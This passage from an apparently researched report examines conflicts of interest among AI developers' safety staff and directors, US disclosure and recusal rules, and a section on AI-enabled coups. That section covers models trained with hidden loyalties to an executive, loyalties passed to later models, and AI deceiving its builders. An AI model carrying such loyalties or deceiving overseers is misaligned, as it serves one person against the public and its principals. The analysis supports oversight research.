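Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky led its development, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. This is a much larger responsibility than his original title suggested.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped many of the company's earlier commitments. In a critical review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that these included a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He noted that Karnofsky had argued for the changes and had not been at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Karnofsky preferred aspirational goals to specific promises.

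Karnofsky published *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) the same day, as a personal view. He predicted that the loss of hard commitments would upset some people, and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

GovAI described two of the reasons for the change. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down to add protections while others did not, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and less responsible companies could take the lead. The old policy also gave the company a motive to avoid declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold, because that would trigger very expensive protections or even a pause. As a result, its public statements could have been misleading about the risk.

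The concern about thresholds is also a concern about conflicts of interest. If a report of danger no longer forces an expensive delay, executives gain less by hiding it, and honest reporting becomes easier. But the company can also admit that a model is dangerous and release it anyway, so the public may get better information but less protection.

Critics can point to a contrast with Karnofsky's earlier position. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he described his work as promoting advance commitments by developers to pause if their protections were not ready. He also expected his proposals to reduce the value of his wife's equity, if they affected it at all. Less than two years later, he led a revision that made a costly pause less likely, a change investors would probably welcome.

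This contrast does not show that the marriage influenced him. He may have changed his mind because competitors had not made similar commitments, or because he had seen how the old thresholds worked at Anthropic. People with no tie to Anthropic have made similar arguments against one company pausing alone. Nearly everyone at Anthropic who could have led the revision also owned shares or hoped to, so a different author might have written a similar policy.

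The approval process provided only a partial check. Under the 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic followed this procedure, Karnofsky's manager and his brother-in-law proposed the revision, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, and his brother-in-law were among the directors who could vote on it. The other directors and the trustees had no family tie to him, but it is not publicly known how closely they questioned the proposal or whether Daniela Amodei voted.

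### Directors and advisers with other posts

Kolter has a tie to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up that tests AI models and that he helped to found. When OpenAI announced in August 2024 that he was joining its board, it named two of his outside jobs, chief technical adviser at Gray Swan and chief expert at Bosch, the engineering company. A month later he became chair of the Safety and Security Committee.

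Gray Swan's potential customers include developers such as OpenAI. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a model released in January 2025, describes a test in which OpenAI gave Gray Swan the model and Gray Swan's users tried to get around the model's safeguards. So a company Kolter co-founded was producing safety evidence about OpenAI's models while he led the committee that oversees their release. If the committee doubted such a test, Kolter would have a reason to defend it. He might also be reluctant to anger a potential customer by delaying its product.

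His work at Gray Swan also helps qualify him for the committee. In 2023 he and several colleagues published an automated method for finding text that makes chatbots ignore their safeguards, and few company directors could question OpenAI's testers as knowledgeably. When OpenAI announced his appointment, it disclosed the Gray Swan post but did not say whether he owned shares in the company or would recuse himself from matters involving it.

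Hendrycks, another co-founder of Gray Swan, gave up his financial interests. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and has advised xAI on safety since 2023 for a symbolic one-dollar salary and no equity, to limit the conflict. He took a one-dollar salary again in 2024 when he began advising Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers.

Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan caused more controversy. In 2024 an organisation linked to the Center for AI Safety sponsored a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them and take precautions. Opponents of the bill complained that Gray Swan could make money from the testing. Hendrycks responded by giving up his shares and challenged the investors who opposed the bill to do the same.

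Hendrycks answered the specific complaint by giving up his shares, since he could no longer profit from the company if the bill passed. At xAI, he is an unpaid adviser, so he has no salary to lose if he is dismissed, but he may still value his access to the company and its founder. xAI can also ignore an adviser, or stop telling him things, more easily than it can an officer with formal powers. Hendrycks is therefore more independent than most safety staff, but his arrangement doesn't give him the power to stop a release.

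Christiano has ties to the US government and to two rival developers. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2021, then founded a research organisation and became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In April 2024 he left the trust to lead AI safety work at the government's US AI Safety Institute. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 while again advising the US government. This time he kept both roles and said he would recuse himself from certain matters.

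His two current posts create what the National Academies call a conflict of obligation. A director must usually keep a company's confidences, while a government adviser may learn things that would help the company or be asked to advise on rules that would restrict it. Resigning from one post, as he did in 2024, removes the conflict. Recusal lets both institutions keep using his knowledge, but it works best if the two jobs seldom overlap, and advising on AI may often overlap with helping to oversee an AI developer.

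### Former colleagues

Many people in AI safety have worked for the same few organisations, so it is hard to decide which career ties are worth recording. Anthropic's seven co-founders are the closest group. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) notes that they left OpenAI together in 2020, that some met more than a decade ago, and that all seven are still at Anthropic. Two of them, McCandlish and Kaplan, each served as Responsible Scaling Officer, and they had a longer history with the chief executive than most appointees with ties to an executive would.

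A weaker tie connects Anthropic to Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2025) wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and later led its research on questions such as how soon powerful AI might arrive. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models and the document that sets out how they should behave. He showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, but wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

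Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy while Karnofsky was one of its leaders, and they now work for the same developer. Carlsmith is not an affiliated appointee, because his job is to shape how a model behaves, not to check an executive's decisions, and there is no public evidence that Karnofsky had anything to do with his hiring. A rule broad enough to cover him would cover a large part of the field, and would do little to help a board identify who might be reluctant to challenge whom.

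Even if no single appointment is improper, a developer that recruits most of its safety staff from organisations whose members already know and fund one another may end up with people who share the same blind spots. Carlsmith chose to publish his reasons for moving, but most employees who change jobs don't.

### Equity held by safety staff

The most common tie is also the least personal: many safety staff own equity in the developer whose models they test.

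The sums are far smaller than the founders' fortunes, but they can matter just as much to the people who hold them. Suppose a tester at Anthropic owns 50,000 shares, which were worth $4.15 million at the offering price. A delay that reduced the share price by 1% would cost her $41,500 on paper and Daniela Amodei about $200 million. Both would lose the same proportion of their shares' value, and the tester may need the money more. But she is less likely to believe that her own report will move the price.

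Equity can also affect what people say after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign and said he expected to give up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity. OpenAI dropped the provision and released former employees from it.

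The agreements are better evidence about a company's power over its staff than anything in the family cases, because they put the threat in writing. They do not show how many people kept quiet because of that threat. Some may have had nothing critical to say, and Kokotajlo's refusal shows that a very large financial stake does not always silence someone.

After a stock market listing, employees can see from day to day how bad news affects their wealth, which could make them more cautious about reporting it. But once they are free to sell their shares, a tester who does so has less to lose from a delayed launch. A developer could encourage safety staff to sell early or pay them more in cash, but it could not do this for a co-founder without changing who owns the company.

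### How much these cases can prove

The table covers a handful of people at three companies, a sample too small and biased to show how common such ties are. The public knows about Karnofsky's ties in 2017 because Open Philanthropy published them, and about much of his later thinking because he answered readers' questions. Anthropic's share listing has since made its founders' holdings public. Google DeepMind and Meta do not appear in the table, perhaps only because nobody there has had to disclose a tie or chosen to write about one.

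Counting known cases would therefore penalize disclosure. A developer that did not disclose that its safety officer was an old friend of the chief executive would appear to have fewer conflicts than one that disclosed a distant connection. Comparisons between people have the same problem, since Karnofsky's detailed statements give critics more to quote than they would have from a colleague who said nothing.

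To learn whether a tie changed a safety decision, an investigator would need to know what the affiliated person decided, what evidence they had, and what a comparable person without the tie would have decided on the same evidence. The 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy comes closest to meeting these requirements, because its author, text and some of the reasons for it are public. But no unaffiliated team wrote its own version from the same internal information, so there is nothing to compare the revision with.

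## Could loyal monitors let a leader misuse AI to gain power?

Loyal monitors could in theory let a leader misuse AI to gain power, because a leader who has chosen the people watching him faces fewer objections and leaks. But no executive at an AI developer is known to have used AI to seize power, or to have appointed friendly monitors in order to do so.

### How AI could replace a leader's helpers

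The most detailed version of the argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought. They ask how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, even a stable democracy. They focus mainly on heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI developers. The AI they consider would be far more capable than any available at the time, and would outperform the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

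Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research while working at Open Philanthropy. The report lists Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, among its many reviewers. Its recommendations would restrict AI executives, so these ties did not obviously soften its conclusions.

Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to obey him, and some of them refuse. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate, and the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than comply. The next official in line carried out the order, but by then the public knew something was wrong.

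Advanced AI could remove this check if a leader replaced his staff with systems that obey him. He might do so openly and without meaning harm. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a developer builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions, but managers argue this would hurt productivity, so it refuses only illegal ones. This limit matters later because some steps towards a coup may be legal.

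A leader could also have a hidden loyalty built into an AI system, so that it appeared to serve its users but actually worked for him. Forethought considers company executives the most likely source of hidden loyalties, because they have so much control over how their companies build models. If such a system helped develop later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and some of those models might be used in government or the armed forces. Finally, a leader could reserve the most capable models for himself and a few others, perhaps for security reasons, and gain an advantage nobody else could match.

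### Where human monitors fit in

Forethought worries more about AI replacing staff than about executives appointing their friends. But most of the safeguards it recommends depend on people to decide which instructions a model should refuse, review records of its use, and examine it for hidden loyalties. A chief executive who fills these posts with people who owe him their careers weakens that human check even before AI replaces any staff.

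Suppose a reviewer notices that the chief executive is using a large share of the company's computing power on a project the board has not heard of. Research companies have many unannounced projects, and nearly all of them are innocent. A reviewer with no tie to him might still ask what this one is for, but a reviewer who is his old business partner is more likely to assume that he has a good reason.

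A loyal monitor can make a plot easier without joining it or even knowing about it. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, Davidson draws on a book in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe it will, because nobody wants to be on the losing side. Plotters sometimes call the senior officers together, announce that everyone has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A minority can win this way if the majority does nothing. By the same reasoning, a monitor who objects early can make a large difference, because she shows colleagues with private doubts that they are not alone.

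### Rulers who appoint loyalists

In what Davidson calls an "executive coup", a head of state gradually removes the limits on his own power, partly by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters. Davidson's clearest example is Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades, but many observers considered it authoritarian by 2020.

Rulers who fear their own armies also rely on loyal appointments. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves against military coups. Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Hafez al-Asad, who took power in 1970, was still in charge in 1999. All three governments filled the posts most useful to plotters with people who had family, ethnic or religious ties to the ruler. Each also built a second army to balance the regular one, and several security agencies that watched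 the army and one another. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein used party files on each member's tribal connections to place people he trusted in key positions and keep others away from power.

But loyalists were scarce. The Alawites, the religious minority from which Asad came, made up about 12% of Syria's population. Quinlivan calculated that even if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 joined the security forces, there would be only 13.7 of them per 1,000 Syrians, while keeping order during an internal conflict can take as many as 20. Large armies therefore had to include people from outside the ruler's group, whose loyalty he could not assume. A leader with a loyal AI system would not face this limit, because the developer could make as many copies as its computers allowed.

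Researchers disagree about how much these methods protect rulers. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, cites several studies in which the methods made coups less likely. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, agrees that coups became rarer, but argues that rulers had mainly gained time and that the underlying risk remained high. In a study of Turkey, Ülgül and Demir conclude that a country with a strong military tradition needs several such methods at once. Even family ties can fail, as when Saddam married two of his daughters to important officials and both sons-in-law later defected. Similarly, an executive who appointed a friend as his monitor could not be certain that she would stay silent.

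### Why a company is different

A head of state can claim a legal right to command the army and the civil service, so he may be able to demand loyal AI systems openly. A chief executive has no such right outside his company and would have to keep the loyalty secret, which Davidson considers much harder technically. It would have to stay hidden for years while employees, customers and outside researchers examined the models with improving methods. Armed forces also use many specialised systems from different suppliers and have their own security checks, so controlling one general-purpose model might not give a chief executive control of the weapons.

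A company also has less power over its staff than Saddam Hussein had over his officers, who risked their lives if they turned against him. An evaluator who resigns can usually find work at a rival. Outside the company, courts can enforce the law against it, investors can withhold money, and competitors can offer customers an alternative.

Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. He thinks this is partly because the weapons need soldiers, who are loyal to the law, and partly because many manufacturers would have to conspire. Both protections would weaken if weapons no longer needed soldiers and one or two developers supplied the AI behind them. He also thinks that chief executives of AI developers face few effective checks in practice. The record of OpenAI's board in 2023 supports this view.

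The comparison with rulers understates the danger in one respect. An army full of loyalists tends to fight badly, and defeat eventually exposes the problem. Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes Article on Coup Prevention in Iraq* summarises political scientist Erica De Bruin's account of Nouri al-Maliki, the prime minister who divided and politicised Iraq's security forces and then took much of the blame when they performed poorly against the Islamic State. She argues that his choice was still rational because a coup has such serious consequences for the leader. A developer with a compliant safety team may suffer no comparable defeat and may even release products sooner than its rivals, so competition would not necessarily correct the problem.

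### Would a plot need accomplices?

The simplest objection is that a plot involving many people would leak. Davidson agrees that a developer today would fail if it told all its employees to keep quiet about a coup, but he worries that AI could reduce the number of people who need to know.

Suppose, as an illustration, that 20 people know about a leader's plan to misuse AI to gain power, and each independently has a 10% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

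| People who know | Chance of secrecy if each has a 10% chance of speaking out | Chance of secrecy if each has a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 67% |
| 3 | 73% | 94% |

Replacing people with AI moves a company down the table, and choosing loyal people moves it to the right. Both make secrecy more likely, while adding an independent monitor makes it less likely. If the three loyalists were joined by a fourth person who would speak out 90% of the time, the chance of secrecy would fall from 94% to about 9%. In reality, people influence one another, so one objection could prompt several more, or a group's silence could discourage its members from speaking out.

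*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, argues that the number of accomplices needed is already falling. It suggests that a model like Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release, would let a smaller group cause targeted disruption, though this is much more limited than taking over a country.

If AI eventually needed no human help, it might not matter who the monitors were, because a leader could dismiss or ignore them. Affiliated monitors are therefore most dangerous before then, when AI can do most of the work but a few people can still see what it is doing and stop it.

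### Could a leader trust his own system?

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, raised a different doubt. An executive who built an AI system with a hidden loyalty to him would know that such systems can deceive people, so he should worry that it was deceiving him too and that a coup would put the AI in charge. Davidson replied that the company might have good evidence that its model had no aims of its own, and that people could probably build in a hidden loyalty on purpose well before one arose by accident. But he agreed that an executive who feared losing control of his AI would hesitate to spread it through the armed forces.

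Filan's doubt also gives the executive a selfish reason to want honest monitors. If he picks monitors who tell him what he wants to hear, he has little reason to believe them when they say the AI is safe. The models of loyalty and competence predict a similar problem for any ruler who prefers a mediocre adviser.

Researchers have begun to test whether hidden loyalties are possible. In April 2025 Forethought described the deception that developers could train into AI as basic and easy to discover. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that people can already train simple versions into openly available models, and that audits that look only at a model's behaviour miss them. It also reports that one widely used model regularly consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically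 sensitive questions. This raises concerns about influence, but consulting someone's opinions is very different from secretly working for him, and a model could pick up the habit without anyone intending it.

Others are less worried, or doubt the concept. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, argues that defenders have structural advantages, though they still have work to do. One reader objected that "loyalty" is hard to apply to language models because they lack a human's continuity. This objection has some force against the idea of an AI that secretly plots and waits for an opportunity, but less against a model that reliably favours one person whenever a relevant question comes up, since that requires no lasting allegiance.

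Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but called the number "very made up". He explained it partly by imagining two steps with a 40% chance each, which multiply to 16%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher because either a company or a head of state might attempt a coup. The 10% estimate covers both, and he did not say how much loyal monitors would add to it.

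### Dividing authority

Forethought recommends that developers divide the work of building a model among different teams and have several people review the code, so that no one person can tamper with it. Human teams should keep control of separate stages even when AI could do all the work. Developers could require several people's permission before anyone uses a model without its normal safeguards, and the security rules should apply to even the most senior executives. Forethought also wants a strong, independent board with the authority to oversee the staff.

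As with the three lines model, these divisions achieve little if everyone depends on the same leader. The security agencies Quinlivan describes watched one another constantly, but they reported to the leadership, so their rivalry protected the ruler. Similarly, audit teams might catch a disloyal employee but would be poorly placed to challenge a chief executive to whom they all answered.

For this reason, Forethought prefers that outside auditors check for hidden loyalties, with access to a model's internal workings and training data. It also wants several independent groups to test whether models follow their rules. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, its own staff could do the deeper audit and outsiders a more limited one. This compromise gives the most revealing work to the people who depend most on the executives, so it works only if someone other than the executives protects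 their jobs. Forethought also recommends secure reporting channels and legal protection for whistleblowers as a last resort.

It also proposes sharing information about a model's abilities and use with many employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties and outside experts. A leader would then have to win over people with different employers and political loyalties. But wider access to the most dangerous capabilities could help terrorists or hostile states, and extra reviews slow research. Forethought therefore suggests limiting access to military capabilities and having several government bodies oversee them.

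A determined leader could still remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that the leader could not change some of them alone, such as the terms of a government contract, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. It also expects many leaders to be opportunists who would never plan a coup but might attempt one if they found that nobody could stop them. Similarly, an executive may appoint friends as monitors for innocent reasons and discover only years later that no one around him will object.

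## Do disclosure and recusal work?

Disclosure and recusal work best when a conflict is narrow and occasional, and much less well when it touches most of a person's job. Disclosing a tie lets other people discount what the person says or object to the appointment. Recusal takes the person out of a particular decision. Neither gives a board a second source of information about a model. US disclosure rules cover close relatives but mostly miss friends, former colleagues and people who owe an executive their careers.

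### What listed companies must reveal about relatives

A private company in the United States has no general duty to tell the public whom it hires. Anthropic was still private, and valued at $60 billion, when Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported that it had hired its president's husband. The duty begins when a company registers to sell shares to the public and has to follow Regulation S-K, a set of disclosure rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

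Item 404 (eCFR, *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*) is the most important rule here. A company must describe any transaction over $120,000 in which it takes part and a "related person" has a material interest. Related persons include directors, executive officers and their immediate family (spouses, parents, children, siblings, step-relatives and in-laws). Anyone who shares an executive's household also counts, except tenants and employees. The company must name the person, explain the relationship and give the approximate sum.

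Employment counts as a transaction under this rule. According to Posner's *New interps under Item 404, related-person transactions*, SEC staff count all of an employee's compensation towards the threshold, not just salary. Stock options count too, and the staff guidance in PwC's *Section 130 Item 404* values an unexercised option at the share price minus the price the employee would pay. Suppose an executive's sister earns $90,000 as a junior tester and holds options to buy 10,000 shares at $60 each. If the shares trade at $83, her options are worth $230,000, so the company must disclose her pay. At a large AI developer, the threshold would exclude very few technical staff.

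The SEC does enforce the rule for relatives in ordinary jobs. LexBlog describes a company that paid a civil penalty for failing to disclose $4.7 million in payments over three years to siblings and children of its executives and directors. The relatives worked as non-executive employees and independent sales agents.

A company's first registration statement must also cover the two fiscal years before its most recent one. Anthropic's public filing of October 2026 therefore had to cover the period since Karnofsky joined in January 2025. The rule would apply to him because he is the spouse of one executive and the brother-in-law of another. But the filing came 21 months after he was hired, though SEC staff could read a draft that Anthropic submitted confidentially in June.

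Item 401 requires a company to disclose family relationships as distant as first cousins, but only among its directors, executive officers and people chosen for those posts, as Deloitte's *Subpart 229.400* sets out. The SEC staff guidance in PwC's *Section 216. Item 401* applies this even to a director whose wife is an executive's first cousin. The rule would cover a head of safety if the company classed her as an executive officer, but it would not cover most evaluators.

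Item 401 also covers some employees below executive rank. An older edition of the rule, reproduced by the online law library Chan Robles, requires companies to identify those who are expected to make significant contributions to the business, and it gives research scientists as an example. The company must describe their careers as it would an executive's, and the Code of Federal Regulations (1997) sets the period at five years. A reader could therefore discover that a leading evaluator and the chief executive had the same previous employer. However, companies that already report to the SEC are generally exempt, and the family-relationship rule does not cover these employees.

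### What the rules miss

The table applies the two rules to several people who might hold a safety role at a listed developer.

| Person in the safety role | Must the company disclose her pay under Item 404? | Must it state the tie under Item 401? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive's wife, below executive rank | Yes, above $120,000 | No |
| Executive's cousin, also an executive officer | No | Yes |
| Executive's cousin, below executive rank | No | No |
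| Friend who shares the executive's home | Yes, above $120,000 | No |
| Friend or former colleague who lives elsewhere | No | No |
| Executive's former wife | No | No |

The last row follows from staff guidance in PwC's *Section 230. Item 404*, under which only current relatives count. This rule is clear and easy to apply, but it stops counting people after a divorce, when they may still have strong feelings about each other. The household test is similarly clear-cut. It would cover Karnofsky when he was a housemate of two OpenAI researchers in 2017, but would stop covering him once he moved next door.

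The rules also miss the people who most need scrutiny, judging by research on listed companies. An evaluator whom the chief executive has twice promoted over more experienced colleagues does not have to report that relationship, and neither does someone who co-founded the chief executive's previous business.

Outside business ties can also go undisclosed. Under Item 404, a director who also sits on another firm's board has no material interest in that firm's dealings with the company if the board seat is her only link to the firm, or if she and the company's other related persons together own less than 10% of the firm. A member of a safety committee could therefore sit on the board of a firm that tests the company's models, own 9% of that firm, and have nothing to disclose under this rule.

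Even when Item 404 applies, it treats a relative's job as a financial matter. A reader may learn that an executive's wife earned $800,000 as a member of technical staff without learning that she decides which tests to run on a new model. The rule also requires companies to disclose other information that is material to investors, but a tie that matters a great deal to public safety may seem trivial to them.

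Companies must describe how they review these transactions, including who applies the policy, what standards they use and whether the policy is in writing. They must also identify any reportable transaction where they did not follow the policy. SEC staff confirmed in 2007 that companies must describe the policy even if they have no transactions to report.

Nasdaq, the exchange Anthropic chose for its shares, also requires a company's audit committee, or another independent body of the board, to review related-party transactions for conflicts of interest on an ongoing basis (Listing Rule 5630). The rule applies to "controlled companies" such as Anthropic, although Reuters reported that they do not need an independent nominating committee.

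The review misses the same conflicts as the disclosure, because Nasdaq uses Item 404's definition of a transaction. An audit committee might also consider only whether the pay is fair. It could approve a market salary for an executive's brother without asking whether the brother should be judging the executive's product.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

In the best-known experiment on disclosure, published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that it can backfire. Participants estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had looked more closely. The estimators earned more if they were accurate. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers disclosed the second incentive to only some of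 the estimators.

Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They were less accurate and earned less than estimators who didn't know about it.

Cain and his colleagues offered two explanations. An adviser who expects people to discount his advice may exaggerate more to compensate. He may also feel that a warned client can look after himself, which makes bias easier to excuse. The three researchers found support for both explanations in further experiments, published in 2011. They also found that showing people unbiased advice alongside biased advice was a partial remedy, because it helped them discount the biased advice.

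Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In six experiments published in 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after he disclosed a conflict, but could feel more pressure to follow his advice. Rejecting it looked like an accusation of dishonesty, or a refusal to help someone who had admitted what he stood to gain. The pressure eased if the disclosure came from a third party, or if people could decide in private or change their minds later.

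Disclosure worked better in other experiments. In a 2014 study by Sah and Loewenstein, advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it often turned it down so that they would have nothing to declare. Sah later found that disclosure could make advice less biased where professional norms put the client first, as in medicine, apparently because it reminded advisers of their duty.

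The original result also does not appear in every setting. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*, a 2013 experiment by Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters, found that disclosure had no clear effect on how often advisers deceived people or how often people trusted them. It used a different game from the coin-jar experiment, so it limits how far the first finding generalises but does not refute it. In a 2021 hospital trial by Susannah Rose, Sah and colleagues, about 1,900 patients received letters, some of which disclosed their doctor's payments from industry. The disclosures improved patients' knowledge of the payments but had no detectable effect on their trust in the doctor or on whether they kept their appointments.

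Disclosure seems more effective when it leads people to avoid conflicts of interest than when others must correct for them.

### Would a board do better than a client?

A board has several advantages over the people guessing at coins. It deals with the same safety officer for years, so it can compare her past reports with what happened later. It can also order a second test and perhaps dismiss her. The power to punish her may matter a lot, because in a 2009 experiment by the accounting researchers Bryan Church and Xi Kuang, disclosure reduced bias when investors could also punish an adviser. A safety officer may also have strong professional norms, which would make her more like the doctors in Sah's work than like a student paid to exaggerate.

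Other differences make a board's task harder. An estimator who distrusts a suggestion of $24 can subtract a few dollars. A director who hears from the officer that a model scored 46% on a hacking test, against a threshold of 50%, has to judge whether a more thorough test would have raised the score by ten points or not at all. Knowing that the officer is an old friend of the chief executive gives the director a reason to worry, but doesn't tell him how much to adjust the score.

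Social pressure is probably stronger in a boardroom too. A director may have to question the officer's report in front of the officer's friend, the chief executive, and then work with both of them for years. The 2013 experiments suggest some precautions. The company secretary could remind directors of the tie, and the committee could discuss the report after the officer and the chief executive have left the room. Both precautions would be easy to adopt, though their effect on real boards is unknown.

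Directors often already know about a tie such as a marriage, especially at a small company, so disclosing it in a prospectus informs only outsiders. Those outsiders can ask awkward questions, but they cannot see the test results.

These experiments also dealt mainly with money, whereas the ties in safety roles include marriage and friendship. An officer who discloses that she is the chief executive's sister might feel freer to favour him, as the coin-jar advisers seem to have done. She might equally become stricter to prove that she is fair. Nobody appears to have tested this with safety staff.

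The best argument for disclosure at an AI developer is that it can influence an executive's choice before the appointment is made. An executive who has to explain publicly why a former business partner will judge their releases may look harder for someone else. US securities rules create this pressure when the candidate is a spouse or sibling, but not when the candidate is a former business partner.

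### Recusal, supervision and pay

Recusal leaves a decision to people without the conflict. It works only if the conflicted person steps out early enough, stops receiving papers about the decision and does not lobby colleagues in private. The substitute also has to be independent. If a chief executive recuses himself and passes the decision to someone whose pay he sets, that person knows what he wants and will still answer to him afterwards.

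A US criminal statute bars federal employees from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter that affects their own financial interests or those of a spouse or minor child, unless they have a waiver or exemption. A separate 1967 law forbids public officials to appoint, employ or promote relatives in an agency they control, or to argue for their appointment. It covers cousins, uncles and nieces as well as closer family, but not friends.

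Private companies usually write their own anti-nepotism rules. A typical policy lets relatives work for the same company but bars them from supervising each other or deciding each other's pay and promotion. This prevents the most obvious favours, but an executive's relative may still report to someone close to the executive, as when Karnofsky reported to Kaplan.

Experience at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggests that institutions disclose conflicts much more readily than they remove people. The FDA asks committees of outside experts whether to approve drugs, which is one of the closest parallels to deciding whether to release a model. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of these committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a financial conflict in 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of committee members recused themselves. Excluding everyone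 with a conflict would usually have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed the majority at any meeting.

A later study of FDA committees by Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted for it about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members with no ties. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such leaning. This supports treating ties to the particular person or firm under scrutiny as more serious than general involvement in the field. The study was observational, though, and companies may hire experts who already like their products.

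Recusal is also practical on these committees because a drug committee has many members and considers one product at a time, so an expert can miss one meeting and vote at the next. AI developers often lack these conditions. A developer may have a single framework officer, and most of her important decisions concern the same few executives.

### Conflict registers and developers' own policies

A conflict register can cover the ties that securities rules miss. Staff declare their interests in it, and the company records what it decided to do about each one. For safety roles, a useful entry would include who proposed the person for the post, who has promoted her, and which decisions she will stay out of. Factual questions work better than asking people to name their "friends", because colleagues will interpret that word differently. A form could ask whether two people have founded a company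 together, shared a home or made joint investments.

Someone has to read the entries in a register of interests and act on them. If the human resources department keeps the register and answers to the chief executive, it will find it hard to object to the chief executive's appointments, so a committee of outside directors should see the entries for senior safety posts. A register also collects private information about people who have done nothing wrong, which is a good reason to limit it to posts with real power over safety decisions.

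Google, which owns Google DeepMind, publishes a code of conduct that goes further than the securities rules. Under the code, employees should avoid acting as the hiring manager for a job when a relative or close friend is a candidate. A romantic relationship between colleagues may also require the company to change their work or end someone's employment. The code applies to business decisions in general and leaves a lot to managers' judgement.

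Google's parent company, Alphabet, must also follow Item 404, but the rule covers relatives of Alphabet's own directors and executive officers. It would cover a DeepMind leader's sister only if Alphabet classed that leader as one of its executive officers.

OpenAI has published general commitments and one specific recusal rule. Its 2018 charter promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise its mission of benefiting everyone. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in it, and that those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The rule covered financial interests but not friendship or dependence on an executive.

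The full policy has been harder to obtain. Wired reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had told the US tax authorities for years that members of the public could inspect its conflict-of-interest rules. When Wired asked to see the rules, OpenAI said its practice had changed and did not provide them. In March 2024, after the inquiry into Altman's dismissal, OpenAI announced that it had strengthened the policy. The announcement did not include the text, so outsiders could not tell from it whether the policy covered friends or former colleagues. More recently, Christiano promised to recuse himself from certain matters, which shows that the OpenAI Foundation uses recusal for its directors.

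Because Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, it must describe its procedures for reviewing related-person transactions, and Nasdaq requires the companies it lists to have a public code of conduct. These rules give outsiders published standards to hold the company to, but they do not require it to explain how it handles friendships between executives and the people who evaluate its models.

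### An executive's wife helps to write the release policy

Suppose the head of product at an AI developer is married to an expert on AI risk. The company hires her to help write the safety framework, which determines when his products can go on sale. She reports to the chief scientist, the couple have told the board about their marriage, and both own shares in the company. They offer to recuse themselves whenever appropriate.

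| Decision | Who steps out | What recusal achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Her pay and promotion | The husband | Removes his direct control, although her manager still has to work with him |
| The board's approval of the framework | The husband, if he is a director | Works if enough directors have no tie to either of them |
| Whether one model has crossed a threshold | The wife | Works if someone else understands the tests |
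| An exception for a delayed product | Both | Works if the person who decides does not depend on the husband |
| Where to set the thresholds | The wife | Removes most of the job she was hired to do |

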